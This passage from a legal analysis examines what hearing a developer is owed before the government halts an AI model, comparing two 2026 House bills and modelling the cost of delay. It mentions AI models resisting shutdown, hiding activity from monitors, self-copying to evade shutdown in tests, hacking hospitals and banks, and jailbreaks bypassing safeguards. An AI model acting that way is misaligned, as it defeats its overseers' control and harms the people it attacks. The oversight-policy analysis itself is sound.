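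The June order probably falls between these two versions. The government acted within a day of hearing from Amazon, which makes its claim of urgency more believable than the FDIC's in *Mallen*, which followed a 41-day delay. But the government has not published the evaluation it says it made, Anthropic had a specific and testable answer, and a narrower restriction was available. A court that saw only this evidence would have good reason to say that Anthropic should have had a short hearing on June 12, with the report in front of it. Classified evidence that an attack was being prepared could lead to the opposite result.

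The protected interest would be the developer's right to keep supplying a product it already sells. Its American business gives it the best claim. Most customers would have to overcome *O'Bannon* before they could ask for their own hearing.

### A model that is attacking outside systems

In the last case, a model is breaking into other organizations' computers, and the developer cannot or will not stop it. Hospitals and banks report the intrusions, which they have traced through their records to accounts on the developer's servers.

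The developer has a protected interest because it still owns the model, but it has almost no claim to a prior hearing. *Hodel* is the best precedent because it let officials close a dangerous mine immediately. *Cold Storage* would allow action on even weaker evidence. The victims' records also support the halt from outside the government, much as the indictment did in *Mallen*.

The order should be no broader than the emergency requires. If the attacks come from a few accounts, closing those accounts may be enough, and officials who switch off the model for hundreds of millions of other people should be able to explain why. Officials could also be wrong about the cause, because a criminal may be directing the model, or someone may have made an attack from elsewhere look as if it came from the developer. The risk of such mistakes is a reason to hear the developer soon after the halt, when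 it can produce its own records, but not a reason to let the attack continue while it looks for them.

The case for the halt also weakens once the attacks stop. As in *Homar*, where the risk of error rose once prosecutors dropped the charges, officials need to reconsider the halt when the facts change. If the developer finds the cause on the second day and repairs it, officials need new reasons to keep the model off for a month.

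## What hearing could come before an AI halt?

Officials may have only minutes to stop a model that is breaking into hospital computer systems, a day to look into a disputed jailbreak, and a week or more before they need to stop a training run. Of two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, one requires no hearing before a halt, and the other requires one except in emergencies.

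### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A July 13 draft of the bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it the year before. An emergency order would work as follows:

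1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", from suspending some accounts to shutting down the system.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime.
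4. The Secretary has five days to decide. Silence counts as a refusal.
5. The company can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

Covered incidents must happen outside structured testing. They include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its activity from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

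The Secretary must give a company "reasonable notice and opportunity for a hearing" before fining it, but not before halting its model. The largest fine is $20 million a day, for defying an emergency order. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $27 million in revenue each day of a halt, so the bill can give more protection against the smaller loss. The likely reason is that a halt, unlike a fine, is sometimes too urgent to wait for a hearing.

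That reason does not apply to every halt the bill allows. Developers have up to 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it. If the Secretary first hears about an incident two weeks after the developer did, and it is already over, waiting a few more hours for a phone call would rarely do any harm.

The review after a halt is quick, with the same five-day limit as for mine closures in *Hodel*. But the Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary refuse the company's petition by doing nothing, and it sets no end date for the halt. The Secretary must explain the decision to Congress but not to the company, which may have to write its petition without seeing the evidence.

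The bill may not cover either incident its sponsors cite. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) names the Hugging Face breach and the cyber abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In June, people had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and officials did not publicly claim that the model had acted on its own. The bill leaves other laws in place, so officials could still use export controls in a case like that.

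Even if Congress passes the bill as written, a developer could argue that the Constitution entitled it to a hearing before a halt, because under *Loudermill* a legislature cannot set the minimum procedure that due process requires. The bill does not prohibit the Secretary from calling the company before signing an order. A court could therefore uphold the law and still find that a particular halt violated due process.

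In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, with no reported amendments. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### A rival bill with notice first

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also before the U.S. Congress, is H.R. 9925, by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill therefore covers training runs, unlike the Kill Switch Act, which applies only to systems that a company already offers to others. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

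Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and "an opportunity to cure and to be heard". The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must then explain why in writing when delivering the order. This is close to what the D.C. Circuit required in *Hesai*.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts.

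*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, concludes that the bill's "due process looks real". But a halt as long as the one in June could end before the Secretary had to hold the bill's later hearing. The horse trainer in *Barchi* won because of a similar problem. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only claims that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. A developer that claimed only that the Secretary had wrongly skipped notice in its case might have to wait for the final order.

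### From a phone call to a full hearing

Officials could use several procedures from the earlier cases before a halt. The times in this table are rough estimates because no court has set a timetable for halting an AI model.

| Procedure | Time needed | Case that supplies it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call and written reply | 2 to 6 hours | *Loudermill* | A technical claim the developer can check quickly |
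| Unclassified evidence and a day to rebut it | 1 to 2 days | *Ralls* | A claim that takes longer to test |
| One-sided application to a judge | A few hours | *Mitchell* | A developer that might copy or publish the weights if warned |
| Full hearing with witnesses | 2 to 6 weeks | *Goldberg* | A long halt that depends on whom to believe |

For a jailbreak, an official could meet the *Loudermill* minimum by sending the developer the exact prompts and the model's answers, saying what order the government is considering, and giving a deadline for a reply. The developer could run the prompts and search its records for signs that anyone had used the jailbreak. A written exchange would also prevent a dispute like the one between Sacks and Anthropic over what each had told the other.

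A full day would let the developer test a more complicated claim. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado proposes that before the government restricts an American model, someone should show that foreign models and models with published weights do not already have the same ability. Anthropic's tests in June addressed whether other models had the same ability. As in *Ralls*, officials could still withhold classified evidence.

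An application to a judge is a weaker safeguard than a phone call because the judge hears only one side, as in *Doehr*. The judge could still require sworn facts, narrow the order and set an early date to hear the developer. An application would be most useful when a warning might defeat the purpose of the halt, but neither bill requires one.

A full hearing takes too long to hold before most halts, unless a narrower restriction can control the danger for several weeks. It is more useful after a halt, when officials want to keep the model off for months.

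Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new independent agency that would review an urgent claim within 72 hours, before the government imposed a temporary order. The agency would then have to issue a written decision within 30 days. Developers spend months testing their own models, but Rasser argues that three days could be enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from testing the model before its release. The agency would need enough staff to do this. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had only about 30 staff.

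### Restricting part of a model in the meantime

A partial restriction can give officials time for a hearing, as the milder measures in *Good* could. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could apply only to certain people, uses or ways of accessing a model, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. For instance, officials could block a model from writing code that exploits software flaws and leave its other functions alone.

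Restrictions like this work only if the developer has built the controls in advance, which Anthropic had not done for nationality in June. The Kill Switch Act would help by requiring developers to be able to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring them to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. An earlier version could keep a hospital's software running while officials and the developer argued about the new one.

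A partial restriction is still a deprivation, so officials would need a reason to impose it without hearing the developer. That reason could be weaker than the one needed for a full halt, because the developer would lose less. Officials would also have to be sure that the restriction worked, since blocking one jailbreak technique does little good if attackers already know three others.

### What a day's delay could cost

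A simple calculation shows when a short exchange with the developer is worth the wait. Suppose a wrongful halt lasts 18 days, as the June halt did, and costs C a day. Suppose also, for illustration, that 20 percent of halts are wrongful if officials act alone, and that a 24-hour exchange cuts this to 10 percent without blocking any warranted halt.

- The exchange prevents a wrongful halt in 10 percent of cases. It therefore saves 0.1 × 18C, or 1.8C, on average.
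- In the 80 percent of cases where a halt is warranted, it starts 24 hours late. If the expected harm in those cases is *h* an hour, the average cost of waiting is 0.8 × 24 × *h*, or 19.2*h*.
- Waiting pays if 19.2*h* is less than 1.8C, which means that *h* must be below about 0.094C.

If a halt costs $10 million a day, the exchange saves $18 million on average. The exchange is worthwhile if a model that needs halting would do less than about $940,000 of expected harm an hour.

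The limit depends heavily on the procedure:

| Change to the example | Waiting pays if hourly harm is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.094C |
| A 4-hour exchange that cuts wrongful halts only to 15 percent | 0.28C |
| A partial restriction that prevents 90 percent of the harm during the 24 hours | 0.94C |
| A later review that ends every wrongful halt after 7 days | 0.036C |

A quick call can be worthwhile at three times the hourly harm, even though it catches only half as many mistakes. The partial restriction helps even more, although the table doesn't include the losses the restriction would cause. The last row uses the longest wait for a decision under the Kill Switch Act, which is two days to petition and five for an answer. If the Secretary corrected every mistake by then, there would be less reason to hold a hearing first, as in *Mitchell*.

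The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. The government has ordered too few AI halts for anyone to know how many would be wrongful, and people still disagree about the one in June. Nobody has measured how many mistakes a day's exchange would prevent, either. A persuasive developer might also talk officials out of a needed halt, which the example assumes never happens.

Catastrophic harm is even harder to include. If a halt costs $10 million a day, waiting 24 hours stops being worthwhile once the expected harm in that time reaches $22.5 million. A cyberattack that would do $1 trillion of damage passes that limit if its chance that day is more than about 1 in 44,000. No existing test can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 44,000 from one of 1 in 4 million, but the two lead to opposite answers. An average also treats a small chance of disaster as no worse than a certain loss of the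 same expected size. A society could recover from losing $22.5 million but perhaps not from the disaster, so it may reasonably pay more to avoid it.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits of an exchange. The developer might fix the problem during the day, or show officials how to halt less of the model. The developer might also value being heard even if it lost, which was Mashaw's point about Eldridge.

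### Should the law guarantee a chance to reply?

Maldonado argues that Congress should pass a law requiring notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, deadlines and an appeal. The government would confidentially tell the developer about a jailbreak and give it a set time to repair the safeguards. Officials would go further only if the repair failed. She expects companies to share less about their products' weaknesses if doing so can get a model recalled. She also expects customers abroad to avoid American AI if Washington can cut it off without warning. She makes an exception for "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

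Rasser would also end a halt automatically if officials missed a deadline, whereas the Kill Switch Act treats silence as a refusal. His rule gives officials a reason to work quickly, but an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model come back online. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could lose its model indefinitely because nobody had read its petition. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit is a reasonable compromise, though 45 days is a long time for a company whose model should never have been halted.

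The argument against any delay is that an emergency power is of little use if officials must wait to use it. None of the supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues directly against hearings, but several stress how fast the danger could develop. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says models may soon run cyberattacks "at machine speed". He adds that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown.

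His second point is the more serious problem for a prior hearing. If a model can read its developer's email, a notice to the developer could also warn the model. An official could phone a named person instead, but the government and the developer would have to arrange that in advance. A guaranteed hearing might also make officials hesitate in a real emergency, for fear that a court would later rule that they should have called first.

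An exception for imminent danger solves most of this problem, and both Maldonado and the FRONTIER Act include one. The harder problem is stopping officials from using the exception every time. The 2018 supply chain law has a similar exception, and the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under that law even though the military could keep using Claude for months. Requiring the Secretary to explain in writing why there was no time for notice would help only if someone outside the department could check the explanation soon. Congress could let a judge review only that question within a few days, and keep the halt in force until the judge decided.
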